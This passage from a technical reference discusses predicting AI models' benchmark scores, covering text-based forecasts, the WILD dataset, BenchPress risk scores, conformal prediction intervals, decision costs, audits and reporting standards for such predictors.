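GPT-5's error was about a third lower than the baseline's, even though the baseline had a small advantage because it used the average of the scores being predicted. An error of 15 points is still too large for most decisions about a single model. A forecast with that error could distinguish a benchmark where GPT-4o would get almost everything right from one it would mostly fail, which may be enough for a researcher deciding which test to build. GPT-5 was also clearly better than chance at predicting which part of a dataset would be harder when everything else about the evaluation was the same.

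The 2025 papers appeared after GPT-5's training data ended, so GPT-5 could not have memorised their scores. It could still have known the older datasets that many of those papers used, so Park and colleagues separated the 974 scores on established datasets from the 549 on datasets introduced by the paper reporting the score. GPT-5's mean error was 14.7 points on established datasets and 15.1 on new ones. The small difference is good evidence that the forecasts don't depend much on remembering a dataset. But the forecasts were for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were already familiar models, so the result doesn't test forecasting for a new model on a new benchmark.

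In a pilot, seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning each forecast 20 scores from the same kind of description. Their mean error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for the baseline, and GPT-5 did better than the students on the same scores. Seven people are too few to establish how well experts can forecast scores, especially without practice or feedback.

### Held-out tasks in WILD

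Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) report a much lower error in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They ran 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks and published the results as the Wide-scale Item Level Dataset (WILD). Their predictor uses item response theory with several abilities per model instead of one, and chooses each question based on the model's previous answers. Its mean error on 112 held-out tasks was below 7 points after 16 questions and below 6 after 128.

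When the method took the length of each question into account, it reached an error of 7 points with about 22,000 tokens of text per model, compared with 141,000 when it ignored length. Questions differ greatly in length, so the number of questions can be a poor guide to how many tokens an evaluation uses.

In each of 20 random splits, Krumdick and colleagues fitted the predictor to 55 models that had answered every question, including those in the held-out tasks, and tested it on the other ten models. The predictor therefore already included an estimate of each held-out question's difficulty. Krumdick and colleagues use "extrapolation" to mean predicting results on tasks the target model hasn't taken, whereas Zhang and colleagues use it to mean predicting results for stronger models. In this reference's terms, their test measures prediction for a new AI model, not a new benchmark.

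The 163 tasks also come from only 27 datasets. Under a random split, the predictor may be given a model's answers on one MMLU subject and then predict its score on another, which is easier than predicting its score on an unrelated test. Every model ran in the same harness, the main analysis left out reasoning models, and the splits ignored release dates. WILD is therefore a well-controlled test of the method, but its results are an optimistic estimate of how well the method would predict the next frontier model's scores in a table of mixed sources.

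Sampling noise adds a bias in the other direction. Krumdick and colleagues held out 128 questions per task, which gives each score a standard error of up to 4.4 points. Even exact predictions of each model's true ability could miss these scores by up to 3.5 points on average, so a good part of the remaining 6 points may be noise.

The errors in this section answer different questions, and ranking the methods by them would be a mistake.

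| Test | What is new | What the predictor knows | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, regression | A stronger model | 50 of its answers on the same benchmark | 13.6, mean |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | A later model | Five of its scores, and earlier models' scores | 4.83, median including zeros |
| Krumdick and colleagues | A randomly chosen model | 128 of its answers on other tasks, and 55 models' answers on the target task | Under 6, mean |
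| Park and colleagues, new datasets | A benchmark | A text description | 15.1, mean |

To test the WILD method on a new benchmark, a researcher would remove one of the 27 datasets for all 65 models, restore the results of a few models, and predict the scores of the rest. Without any restored results, the method would have no difficulty values for the new questions and could not make a prediction, so only the text forecast would be available. Repeating the test with results from one, two and then five models would show how many evaluations a laboratory has to run on a new benchmark before past scores become more useful than a description.

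## Estimating the uncertainty of a single prediction

BenchPress's median error of 4.63 points is a poor guide to the error of any one prediction, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that the typical error varied by a factor of about 40 across the 84 models. Someone using a predicted score of 62 for one model on one benchmark therefore needs a range for that prediction.

### Why a prediction can miss

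A prediction can differ from the score that someone later reports for three reasons:

- Noise in the score. Averaging several runs reduces it.
- Uncertainty in the fitted predictor. The model or the benchmark may have few known scores, or the model may have strengths that two factors can't describe. More data usually help.
- Differences between sources. More runs don't remove this error, and neither do more scores from the old sources.

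If the three errors are independent, their variances add. Suppose their standard deviations are 2, 5 and 5 points (invented numbers). The total standard deviation is then $\sqrt{2^2 + 5^2 + 5^2} = 7.3$ points. If the total error follows a bell curve, its 90% range is about ±12 points. Averaging away all the noise in the score, which is the 2-point error, would narrow the range only to ±11.6.

One way to estimate the uncertainty of the fitted predictor is to make the same prediction with several reasonable methods and see how much they disagree. But this can't detect a difference between sources. If all the methods were fitted to developers' scores, they may all predict 62 for a model that a leaderboard will score at 54.

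### BenchPress's risk score

To estimate how reliable each prediction is, Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second model to predict the size of BenchPress's error. They trained it on the cells they had hidden, where they know the actual error, using sixteen inputs that are available before anyone runs the benchmark.

Eight inputs measure disagreement among predictors, four for each of two sets of predictions. One set comes from BenchPress run at three penalty strengths, and the other comes from twelve other methods that can fill every cell. The four inputs are the standard deviation, the median absolute deviation, the width of the middle 80%, and the distance from BenchPress's prediction to the set's median. Five of the twelve methods are BenchPress's method with a different transform of the scores, and four are versions of Soft-Impute, so the twelve probably share many mistakes.

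The other eight inputs measure how much nearby data the table holds:

- for the AI model, its number of known scores and their median
- for the benchmark, its number of known scores, their median and their standard deviation
- for the most similar other model, its correlation with the target and the number of benchmarks they share
- for the most similar other benchmark, its correlation with the target.

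A small neural network combines the inputs into a risk score, $r$, which is higher when the network predicts a larger error. It learns to predict $\log(1 + |\hat s - s|)$, so a few very large errors don't dominate the fit.

The risk score becomes an interval through conformal scaling. For each cell in a calibration set, the researcher divides the actual error by the risk score. The 90th percentile of these ratios is the scale, $q$, and the interval for a new prediction is

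$$\hat s \pm q\,r.$$

Suppose 90% of the calibration cells had errors no larger than 2.5 times their risk scores. A prediction of 62 with a risk score of 4 then gets a margin of 2.5 × 4 = 10 points, or a range of 52 to 72. Another prediction of 62 with a risk score of 1.5 gets a range of about 58 to 66.

The network only has to get right how many times riskier one prediction is than another. The units of the risk scores don't matter, because if the network doubled all the scores, the ratios and the scale would halve, and the intervals would stay the same.

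### How well the estimate works

Keeping only the predictions with the lowest risk scores reduces the median error considerably.

| Cells kept, lowest risk first | Median absolute error |
|---|---|
| All | 4.63 points |
| 60% | 3.10 points |
| 40% | 2.51 points |
| 20% | 1.83 points |

However, the test may overstate how well the risk score works. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid cells in 30 random rounds and trained the network on 29 of them to predict errors in the remaining one. They made about 20,000 predictions for 2,604 cells, so they hid each cell nearly eight times on average. When the network predicted a cell's error, it could therefore have already trained on that cell's error from another round, with almost the same inputs. They write that the network learns a cell's risk only from other cells. That would require removing these repeats from the training data, which they don't mention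 doing. Keeping each cell's errors from all rounds together, in either the training data or the test data, would avoid the problem.

Predictions may be least useful in the most trusted cells. Scores are easier to predict on benchmarks where all models score about the same, and the network has access to each benchmark's spread. Guessing the mean would also give a small error on such a benchmark. Reporting that baseline's error on the same 20% of cells would show how much BenchPress's 1.83-point error improves on guessing the mean.

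The intervals are much wider than the median errors might suggest.

| Inputs to the risk score | 80% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement only | 19.4 points wide | 27.4 | 36.4 |
| Nearby data only | 20.4 | 29.2 | 38.8 |
| Both | 19.6 | 27.0 | 35.4 |

A 90% interval 27 points wide would put a prediction of 62 between 48.5 and 75.5. The median error of 1.83 points can be much smaller because only half the errors in the most trusted cells have to fall below it, while the interval has to contain 90% of errors across the whole table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't give separate widths for the trusted cells, which should have narrower intervals. They also don't give the width of an interval that ignores the risk score, so it is unclear how much the score helps. Combining the two kinds of input narrowed the 90% interval by only 0.4 points compared with using disagreement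 alone.

Large errors are more common than a bell curve would imply. BenchPress's 95% interval is 35 points wide, whereas a bell curve with the same median error, 4.63 points, would give one 27 points wide.

In a separate test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured how the intervals change as a benchmark gains scores. For each of the 23 benchmarks with at least 30 known scores, they held out 10 scores and revealed between 5 and 20 of the others. They set each benchmark's 80% interval using the other 22.

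| Scores revealed | Median error | Coverage | Median width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.83 points | 79.9% | 32.3 points |
| 10 | 4.96 | 79.8% | 25.3 |
| 15 | 4.93 | 80.0% | 23.3 |
| 20 | 4.69 | 79.8% | 23.0 |

Coverage is the share of held-out scores that fall inside their intervals. Most of the narrowing in the intervals came between five and ten scores, and the last five scores narrowed them by only 0.3 points.

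The coverage figures are weak evidence that the intervals are accurate for individual benchmarks. An 80th percentile calculated from 22 benchmarks is almost the same as one calculated from all 23, so roughly 80% of the pooled cells will fall inside the intervals however much the benchmarks differ. Coverage could be 60% on some benchmarks and 100% on others. Separate figures for each benchmark would be more informative, although a figure based on ten held-out scores would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

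### What conformal prediction guarantees

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, describe the standard version, split conformal prediction. The researcher fits the predictor to one part of the data and calculates its absolute errors on $n$ calibration cases from the other part. For coverage of $1-\alpha$, the margin is the error with rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

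when the errors are sorted from smallest to largest. With 99 calibration errors and a target of 90%, this is the 90th smallest.

The guarantee holds if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. The errors don't have to be normally distributed, and the predictor doesn't have to be good, although a bad predictor gets wide intervals. The guarantee still holds if the researcher divides every error by a risk score, provided the risk model is fitted to separate data.

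BenchPress's procedure only approximates this because its calibration and test rounds share many cells. A bigger limitation is that the calibration cells are published scores hidden at random. These are roughly exchangeable with one another, but not with the table's empty cells, which tend to lie in sparser rows and columns, or with scores for later models or from new sources. BenchPress's 90% intervals therefore don't have guaranteed coverage for most of the predictions people want.

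### Coverage for one source

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only on average over all cases. Suppose 80% of the scores in a table come from developers and 20% from a leaderboard whose protocol lowers every score by eight points. The predictor estimates scores under the developers' protocol, and its other errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. A margin of ±10.2 points then covers the intended 90% of all scores, but it covers 96% of the developers' scores and only 67% of the leaderboard's.

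Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't report coverage by source or by date. They give the widths of their 90% intervals but not the coverage achieved. Their test by benchmark pools all the held-out cells, and for the test on 27 later models they report only median errors. So there is no published evidence on whether BenchPress's 90% intervals contain 90% of an independent laboratory's results, or 90% of the results for models released after the fitting data.

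Anyone could calculate coverage separately for these groups from the released records, but the estimates would be rough for small groups. With 50 independent scores and a true coverage of 90%, the standard error of the estimated coverage is 4.2 percentage points, and it is larger if many of the scores come from the same few models. A stricter check would also exclude the source, or the later models, from the data used to fit the predictor and set the scale.

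If a source already has many scores, a researcher can calibrate the intervals for that source using only the prediction errors on its scores. This gives a guarantee for further scores from that source, as long as they are exchangeable with the ones it has already published. The method doesn't work for a source that isn't in the table, because there are no errors to calibrate with.

### Intervals for a new source

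Ordinary conformal prediction treats 500 scores from one developer as 500 separate pieces of evidence, but if they share a protocol, they are closer to one piece of evidence about what a new source will report. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) introduced conformal methods for such grouped data, as an alternative to random-effects models that assume a particular distribution.

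The simplest method draws one score at random from each source and discards the rest. Suppose $K$ sources played no part in fitting the predictor, and the researcher records the absolute error on one score from each. If these sources and the new one are exchangeable, the new source's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $K+1$. The widest finite margin that the data can justify is the largest of the $K$ errors. It fails only if the new error is larger than all of them, which has probability $1/(K+1)$. A finite 90% interval therefore requires

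$$\frac{K}{K+1} \ge 0.9, \quad \text{so} \quad K \ge 9.$$

With eight sources, the largest error guarantees only 8/9 (88.9%) coverage, so the method has to return an infinite interval for any higher coverage. An 80% interval needs at least four sources, and a 95% interval needs at least nineteen. The random-effects prediction interval calculated earlier was finite with only five sources because it assumed that the sources' true errors follow a bell curve.

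Nine sources are the minimum, and the margin is unstable because it depends on the single largest error. The 90% coverage is an average over the sets of nine sources a researcher might have had. If the sources are independent, 13% of such sets ($0.8^9$) give an interval that covers less than 80% of new sources' scores.

Lee and colleagues' hierarchical conformal prediction uses all the scores. Each source gets a weight of $1/(K+1)$, divided equally among its scores, and the remaining $1/(K+1)$ goes to an imaginary infinite error that represents the new source. The margin is the 90th percentile of this weighted collection. Adding scores from the old sources makes the margin depend less on which scores happened to be drawn, but it doesn't reduce the weight on the infinite error, so the minimum is still nine sources. The intervals are also conservative when there are few sources. To guarantee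 90% coverage, the margin must cover 99% of the weighted past errors with ten sources, but only 91.8% with 50.

Lee and colleagues compared four methods in 500 simulated trials with a target of 80%. They fitted a regression on half of the groups and used the other half for calibration.

| Method | Coverage, 20 groups of 2 | Width | Coverage, 100 groups of 5 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal | 85.5% | 5.42 | 81.3% | 3.84 |
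| Same weights without the infinite error | 76.6% | 4.36 | 79.5% | 3.69 |
| One observation per group | 81.8% | 4.82 | 80.5% | 3.85 |
| A percentile within each group, then across groups | 89.4% | 5.75 | 96.3% | 6.34 |

Leaving out the infinite error made the intervals too narrow with 20 groups but had little effect with 100. Drawing one observation per group gave good average coverage, but the results varied more from trial to trial. Even a perfect predictor would need intervals 3.62 wide in this simulation, so with 100 groups the first three methods' intervals could not be much narrower.

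For score tables, it is hard to justify the assumption that the new source is exchangeable with the old ones, as if all came at random from one population of sources. A table of developers' own reports can't support this assumption for an independent laboratory, however many developers it includes, and the same limitation applies to leave-one-source-out validation.

A laboratory may have run a few benchmarks under its own protocol before it asks for a prediction. Hierarchical conformal prediction can't use those scores, because the number available so far may be unrelated to how many scores the other sources eventually published. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, solve this by picking an old source at random from those with more scores than the laboratory has so far. They assume that the laboratory will end up with the same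 number of scores as that source, and remove that source from the calibration data. They then use half of the laboratory's known scores to adjust the prediction to its protocol, and add the prediction errors on the other half to the calibration errors.

The laboratory's own scores may do little to reduce the number of sources required. Suppose the laboratory has four scores and the donor has 20. Two of the four are used to adjust the prediction, which leaves 18 places for calibration errors, 16 of them still unknown. The weight on the infinite error is therefore 16/18 of one source's share. A finite 90% interval then requires eight calibration sources plus the donor, so the total is still nine. The main benefit of the four scores is a more accurate prediction.

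The method also needs the stronger assumptions that the number of scores a source publishes is unrelated to how its scores are distributed, and that the scores within a source are independent draws from one distribution. A pooled table probably violates both, because developers choose which results to publish and errors in scores for the same model tend to be correlated. A laboratory with at least nine scores that it didn't use for fitting could instead calibrate on those alone, if it is willing to assume that its next score is exchangeable with them.

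### When new cases differ from old ones

Sometimes the sources stay the same but the mix of models or benchmarks changes. *Conformal prediction under covariate shift*, as a 2019 paper of that name calls it, corrects for this by giving each past error a weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

where $x$ describes the case and the two densities measure how common such cases are in the new and old data. Suppose 80 of 100 calibration errors come from small models and 20 from frontier models, but 80% of future predictions will concern frontier models. Each small model's error gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each frontier model's error gets 0.8/0.2 = 4.

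*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that the correction reduces the effective sample size, which makes coverage more variable. A common estimate of this size is $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. In the example, the 100 errors have an effective sample size of 10,000/325, or about 31.

Weighting also depends on assumptions that are hard to meet here. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the distribution of scores for a given $x$ must stay the same, but a new protocol changes it. Adding the protocol to $x$ doesn't help if no old score used it, because then $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ is zero and the weight is undefined. More generally, *JAWS* (2022) requires the old data to include every kind of case that can occur in the new data. Models stronger than any in the table fail this condition too. Weighting can therefore correct for a shortage of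 frontier models in the calibration data, but not for a harness that is missing from it.

The researcher must also know or estimate the weights, and the mix of new cases must not depend on the calibration data. It would depend on that data if a laboratory fitted a predictor and then asked only about the models with the highest predicted scores. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) develops methods for cases with this dependence.

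*Conformalized matrix completion* (2023) handles the empty cells of a table by weighting each known cell according to the probability $p$ that its score would be known. The weight is $(1-p)/p$, the expected number of missing cells for each known cell with the same $p$. A popular model on a popular benchmark, with $p = 0.8$, gets a weight of 0.25, while an obscure pair with $p = 0.1$ gets a weight of 9. This method suits the sparse parts of the BenchPress table, but the researcher has to estimate $p$ from the pattern of filled cells, and the guarantee weakens as those estimates get worse. These estimated weights also can't correct for low scores that developers withhold.

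## Deciding whether a prediction can replace an evaluation

A prediction can replace an evaluation if its likely error is too small to change the decision that depends on it. The same predicted score can therefore be accurate enough for one user but not for another.

### Naming the target

The first step in *Developing clinical prediction models* is to name the population, outcome, setting, user and decision. For an AI evaluation, the target might be Model D's score on version 2 of a coding benchmark, run in the laboratory's own harness at high reasoning effort and without internet access. The decision would be whether to release the model.

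The decision should determine the evaluation protocol. A company choosing a coding assistant needs scores from tests run with the tools its programmers use. A safety team may need scores from tests run with the strongest available scaffold, because a weak one could fail to reveal abilities that users will later find.

BenchPress predicts the score that would appear in the mixed public record, so anyone who needs a score under one particular protocol should treat that protocol as a new source and allow for the extra error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos aim only to predict roughly what a model will score, which they consider enough for deciding whether to run an evaluation.

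### Ranking models

Ranking models requires less accuracy than predicting their scores, because an error matters only if it reverses the order of two models. To test this, Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled in each benchmark's hidden scores with predictions and kept the known scores. They then checked the order of every pair of models with at least one hidden score.

| True gap between the models | Pairs | Correct order |
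|---|---|---|
| Any | 589,830 | 83.8% |
| At least 1 point | 561,283 | 86.3% |
| At least 2 points | 531,498 | 88.0% |
| At least 5 points | 454,090 | 92.1% |

The percentages are medians across benchmarks. If we treat them as averages over all pairs, BenchPress correctly ordered only about 56% of the pairs less than five points apart, which is little better than chance.

The 92.1% figure is hard to use because it depends on the true gap, which nobody knows before running the evaluations. Accuracy for pairs with a predicted gap of at least five points would be more useful, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't report it. Most of their pairs also included one real score, which probably made them easier to rank than two unmeasured models. About a third of the pairs compared two predictions if they hid half of the scores, or about a fifth if they hid a third.

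BenchPress is less reliable at finding the best models. On the median benchmark, it recovered 72.4% of the true top tenth, 79.3% of the top fifth and 83.9% of the top 30%. The top tenth contained only two or three models on average, so missing one could leave out a large part of the group.

Much of the ranking accuracy comes from general capability. In a separate test, BenchPress correctly ordered 78.9% of pairs at least five points apart when given only a model's GPQA Diamond score. Adding scores from nine more benchmarks raised this to 88.9%, partly because the test counted the provided scores as exact predictions.

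In all these tests, the "correct" order is the one in the public table. A different scaffold can reverse that order, as happened with the two Claude models on CORE-Bench Hard. BenchPress is therefore suitable for sorting models into broad groups, but choosing between two close candidates requires evaluating both under the same protocol.

### Choosing which evaluations to run

Suppose a team has 40 benchmarks and can run only ten. A prediction error can lead the team to waste a run on a benchmark whose result is close to what they expected, or to skip one that would have revealed a weakness.

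BenchPress can convert its risk score into a trust probability. Zeng and Papailiopoulos group held-out predictions by risk and calculate the share in each group that fell within a chosen distance of the real score. If 90% of predictions with risk similar to that of a predicted benchmark score were within five points, a team might skip that benchmark and spend its budget on one where the share was 50%.

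Predictions are much better substitutes for evaluations on some benchmarks and models than on others. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, the median percentage error was below 15% for 74 of the 84 models and 35 of the 49 tested benchmarks. The remaining 14 benchmarks are good candidates for actual evaluation, as are most of the other 84 benchmarks in the table until someone tests them in the same way.

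Skipping a run also means losing information beyond the score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that running a benchmark can show where a model fails and whether it may have seen the test data before.

### A safety threshold

Suppose a developer requires a score of at least 50 on a safety test before releasing a model, and BenchPress predicts 58. BenchPress's 90% intervals average 27 points wide, and at that width the likely range is 44.5 to 71.5. This range includes scores below 50, so the developer must run the test.

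An interval of that width would exclude the threshold only if the prediction were above 63.5 or below 36.5. Even a prediction of 63.5 would leave about a 5% chance of a failing score, because a 90% interval misses 10% of cases, roughly half on each side. The chance could be higher for an independent laboratory's test, where the intervals' coverage is unknown.

### Comparing the cost of an error with the cost of a run

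Whether a 5% chance of failure is acceptable depends on the costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the model would fail the test, $L_a$ the cost of accepting a model that would fail, and $L_r$ the cost of rejecting one that would pass. Without the evaluation, accepting the model has an expected cost of $pL_a$, and rejecting it has an expected cost of $(1-p)L_r$. The user would choose the cheaper option, so an evaluation that costs $C$ is worth running if

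$$C < \min\{pL_a,\ (1-p)L_r\}.$$

For the prediction of 58, a bell curve with a 90% range of ±13.5 points gives $p$ = 16%. The two invented decisions below both involve this prediction and a $5,000 evaluation.

| | Releasing a model | Continuing a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of accepting a model that would fail | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of rejecting a model that would pass | $100,000 | $20,000 |
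| Expected cost of accepting | $160,000 | $1,600 |
| Expected cost of rejecting | $84,000 | $16,800 |
| Best choice | Run the evaluation | Continue without it |

The rule assumes that the evaluation gives the right answer. A noisy evaluation prevents fewer mistakes, so it is worth less.

In the release example, the developer could skip the test and accept the model only if $p$ were below 0.5% ($5,000 divided by $1,000,000). On the bell curve, this would require a prediction of at least 71, but BenchPress makes large errors more often than a bell curve implies. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 independent past cases without a single failure, and few sources in a pooled table are likely to have that many.

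Doctors weigh errors in a similar way. *Developing clinical prediction models* gives the example of British guidance that recommends cholesterol-lowering treatment when a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke reaches 10%. This threshold implies that failing to treat someone who would have one is nine times as bad as treating someone who would not.

The guide recommends decision curve analysis, which compares the benefit of using a model with the benefit of treating everyone or no one. This analysis can show that a mediocre predictor is useful for some decisions. The guide's example, a model of relapse in multiple sclerosis, had a c statistic of only 0.65, but using it was better than treating everyone or no one when the risk threshold for more intensive treatment was between 15% and 30%.

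A laboratory can make the same comparison with held-out scores. Suppose 12 of the 100 past models predicted to pass a test failed it. Each evaluation costs $5,000 and each missed failure costs $100,000.

| Policy | Evaluations | Missed failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every evaluation | 100 | 0 | $500,000 |
| Run none | 0 | 12 | $1,200,000 |
| Run those with the threshold inside the interval | 40 | 1 | $300,000 |

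If the last policy missed three failures instead of one, it would cost as much as running every evaluation. The held-out scores should come from the target protocol, since a shift between sources could easily cause those two extra misses.

### Recalibrating with a few runs

A laboratory can adapt an existing predictor by running a few evaluations under its own protocol. *Developing clinical prediction models* lists three kinds of update: recalibration, such as adjusting the intercept; revision, which re-estimates some parameters; and extension, which adds new predictors. Recalibration needs the least data and also works for complex models. In one study of recovery from stroke, a machine-learning model needed recalibration on new patients, which the researchers did by fitting a logistic regression to its predictions.

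Suppose that a laboratory runs five evaluations and finds that the predictions were too high by 10, 2, 9, 1 and 8 points, an average of 6. Part of this average is chance, so the best correction is smaller:

$$6 \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

With the earlier invented values of 5 points for the standard deviation between sources ($\tau$) and 4 for the other errors ($\sigma$), the correction is 5.3 points, which lowers the prediction from 58 to 52.7. This is much closer to the safety threshold, so the developer has even more reason to run the test.

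The five runs should cover several AI models. If they all use one model, the correction will include that model's peculiarities and may be wrong for others. The laboratory also needs further runs to check the result.

### Auditing skipped evaluations

A predictor that works today may fail later. EuroSCORE, a 1999 model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, consistently overestimated deaths in data from 2001 to 2011, and its calibration worsened over time.

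A laboratory that skips evaluations may not notice when its predictions become less accurate, because it no longer sees the actual scores. It can detect the decline with random audits, in which it runs a random sample of the evaluations it had decided to skip and compares the results with the predictions. The sample must be random because auditing only the suspicious cases would exaggerate the error, and auditing only the cheap ones could hide it.

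Suppose the laboratory audits 20 predictions with 90% intervals. If the intervals are accurate, about two scores should fall outside them. Five or more would do so only 4% of the time, so five is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. If coverage had fallen to 70%, the audit would reach that threshold 76% of the time. These figures assume independent errors, so the sample should be spread over many models.

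The average error can reveal a shift sooner. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of 20 errors has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a shift of 5 points would usually be detectable.

The pattern of errors can help the laboratory choose a remedy. If most predictions are wrong by a similar amount in the same direction, recalibration may be enough. If the errors have grown in both directions, the laboratory should refit the predictor with results from newer models. If the errors differ by harness or tool use, the predictor needs a term for the evaluation protocol.

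A new version of a benchmark, or a new kind of model like the first reasoning models, justifies refitting without waiting for an audit. Public data also accumulate quickly, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos's collection almost doubled between May and August 2026. Whenever the table changes, they advise reselecting the small set of benchmarks to run and checking whether two factors are still enough. The intervals also need recalculating after a refit, because the old ones describe the old predictor's errors.

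### Outcomes that capability predicts poorly

BenchPress works because most benchmark scores rise with general capability. The benchmark in its table that correlates least with the others is "Safety (OLMES suite)". Its strongest correlation is 0.62, with the programming test HumanEval, whereas the typical benchmark has a correlation of 0.97 with its closest match. A straight line based on the closest match therefore explains 39% of the variation in the safety suite's scores, compared with 94% for the typical benchmark (the squares of the correlations).

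Predicting the safety score from HumanEval gave a median error of 5.81 points, compared with 4.63 for BenchPress overall. Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't give the error of guessing the suite's average, so it is unclear whether HumanEval helps at all. They also don't mention holding out any models in this comparison, so 5.81 may be too low.

A user can't tell from a predicted safety average whether to expect a model to comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, because the average can combine tests of both. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, describes a safety suite that averages several tests and uses a second model, WildGuard, to classify answers as refusals or compliance. One of its tests, HarmBench, consists of harmful requests. Another, XSTest, includes harmless requests that look harmful, so a model that refuses everything scores badly on it. *Olmo 3*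 (2025), a report on a later open model, lists one model with scores of 99.7 on HarmBench and 87.9 on XSTest, and another with 73.5 and 93.9.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a similar split within one benchmark, R-Judge, in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are safe. Across 20 models, MMLU scores correlated at 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but at only 0.16 with specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe. With so few models, the 95% interval for the second correlation runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.6, so the true correlation could be zero or moderate.

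The study also shows that small samples can mislead. The correlation between MMLU and specificity had been 0.85 for the first nine models. The correlation between specificity and safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, was −0.64 for seven models but 0.02 for 18. The median correlation between the safety benchmarks was 0.22, and a standard test found no common factor, although 18 models are too few to rule one out. A method like BenchPress would have little shared structure to learn from.

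### Triage and evidence of safety

Predictions are well suited to triage because the predictor only has to put evaluations in a sensible order, audits can measure its mistakes, and the team can still run a skipped benchmark later. Predictions can also help catch errors after a run. If a model scores 30 points below its prediction, the team should check for a broken harness before concluding that the model is weak.

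If triage leads every laboratory to skip the same benchmarks, the table will have no recent scores for them, and predictions will get worse without anyone noticing. Publishing the audit results would reduce this risk.

Using a prediction as evidence of safety is much harder to defend. A prediction is based on how other models behaved and on the new model's results on other evaluations. If the new model has a dangerous tendency that none of its known scores reflect, the prediction will miss it. A developer could also run the test only when the prediction is unfavourable, and rely on the prediction otherwise.

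*Safetywashing* (2024), a large comparison of safety benchmarks, argues that developers can present ordinary capability gains as safety progress when a safety score closely follows capability. If BenchPress can accurately predict a safety score from maths and coding results, that score adds little information beyond capability. A safety test that does add information will be hard to predict from those results, so evaluators have to run it.

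Tests of dangerous capabilities are different because the capability itself is the danger. For these tests, it is reasonable to use a prediction to add safety measures, but not to waive them. A high predicted score on a hacking benchmark is a good reason to test a model early or restrict access during testing, but a low predicted score is a poor reason to skip the test, because the models of most concern may be stronger than any in the table, and predictors tend to do badly on such models.

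### What to report

Readers can judge a predictor only if its developers report how they built and tested it. The guidance by Debray and colleagues includes a 19-item checklist, TRIPOD-Cluster, most of which applies to evaluation scores with small changes.

| TRIPOD-Cluster items | What to report for evaluation scores |
|---|---|
| Data sources (4a, 4b) | The rules for including sources, who ran each evaluation, and which scores are copies |
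| Preparation (7a, 10a) | How the researchers merged names and settled conflicts, and how many scores remained after each step |
| Risk of bias (7b, 11) | For each source, whether it tested its own models or could withhold poor results |
| Differences from the target (7c) | How the protocols in the test data differ from those in the fitting data |
| Missing data (7d) | How many cells are empty, the likely reasons, and how the predictor treats them |
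| Validation (8b) | Which cells, models, dates or sources the researchers held out, and whether they repeated every preparation step |
| Performance (13a) | Errors with uncertainty, overall and for each source, leaving out revealed scores |
| Heterogeneity (8f, 13b) | The between-source variance and a prediction interval for a new source |
| Updating (8g, 14) | Any recalibration or refitting, and the errors afterwards |
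| Intended use (17) | The decisions, protocols and kinds of models that the tests support |

The checklist covers only reporting, so a study can complete every item and still have used a poor method. BenchPress meets several items, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe their filters and random splits in detail, release their data and code, and state that the table mixes protocols. The main gap is item 13a, because they don't report errors by source. They also give two incompatible figures for the share of scores that come from developers, which leaves item 4b unclear.

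For item 17, the published tests support using BenchPress to sort models into broad groups and to decide which benchmarks to run first, but not to decide whether a model meets a safety threshold under a particular laboratory's protocol.
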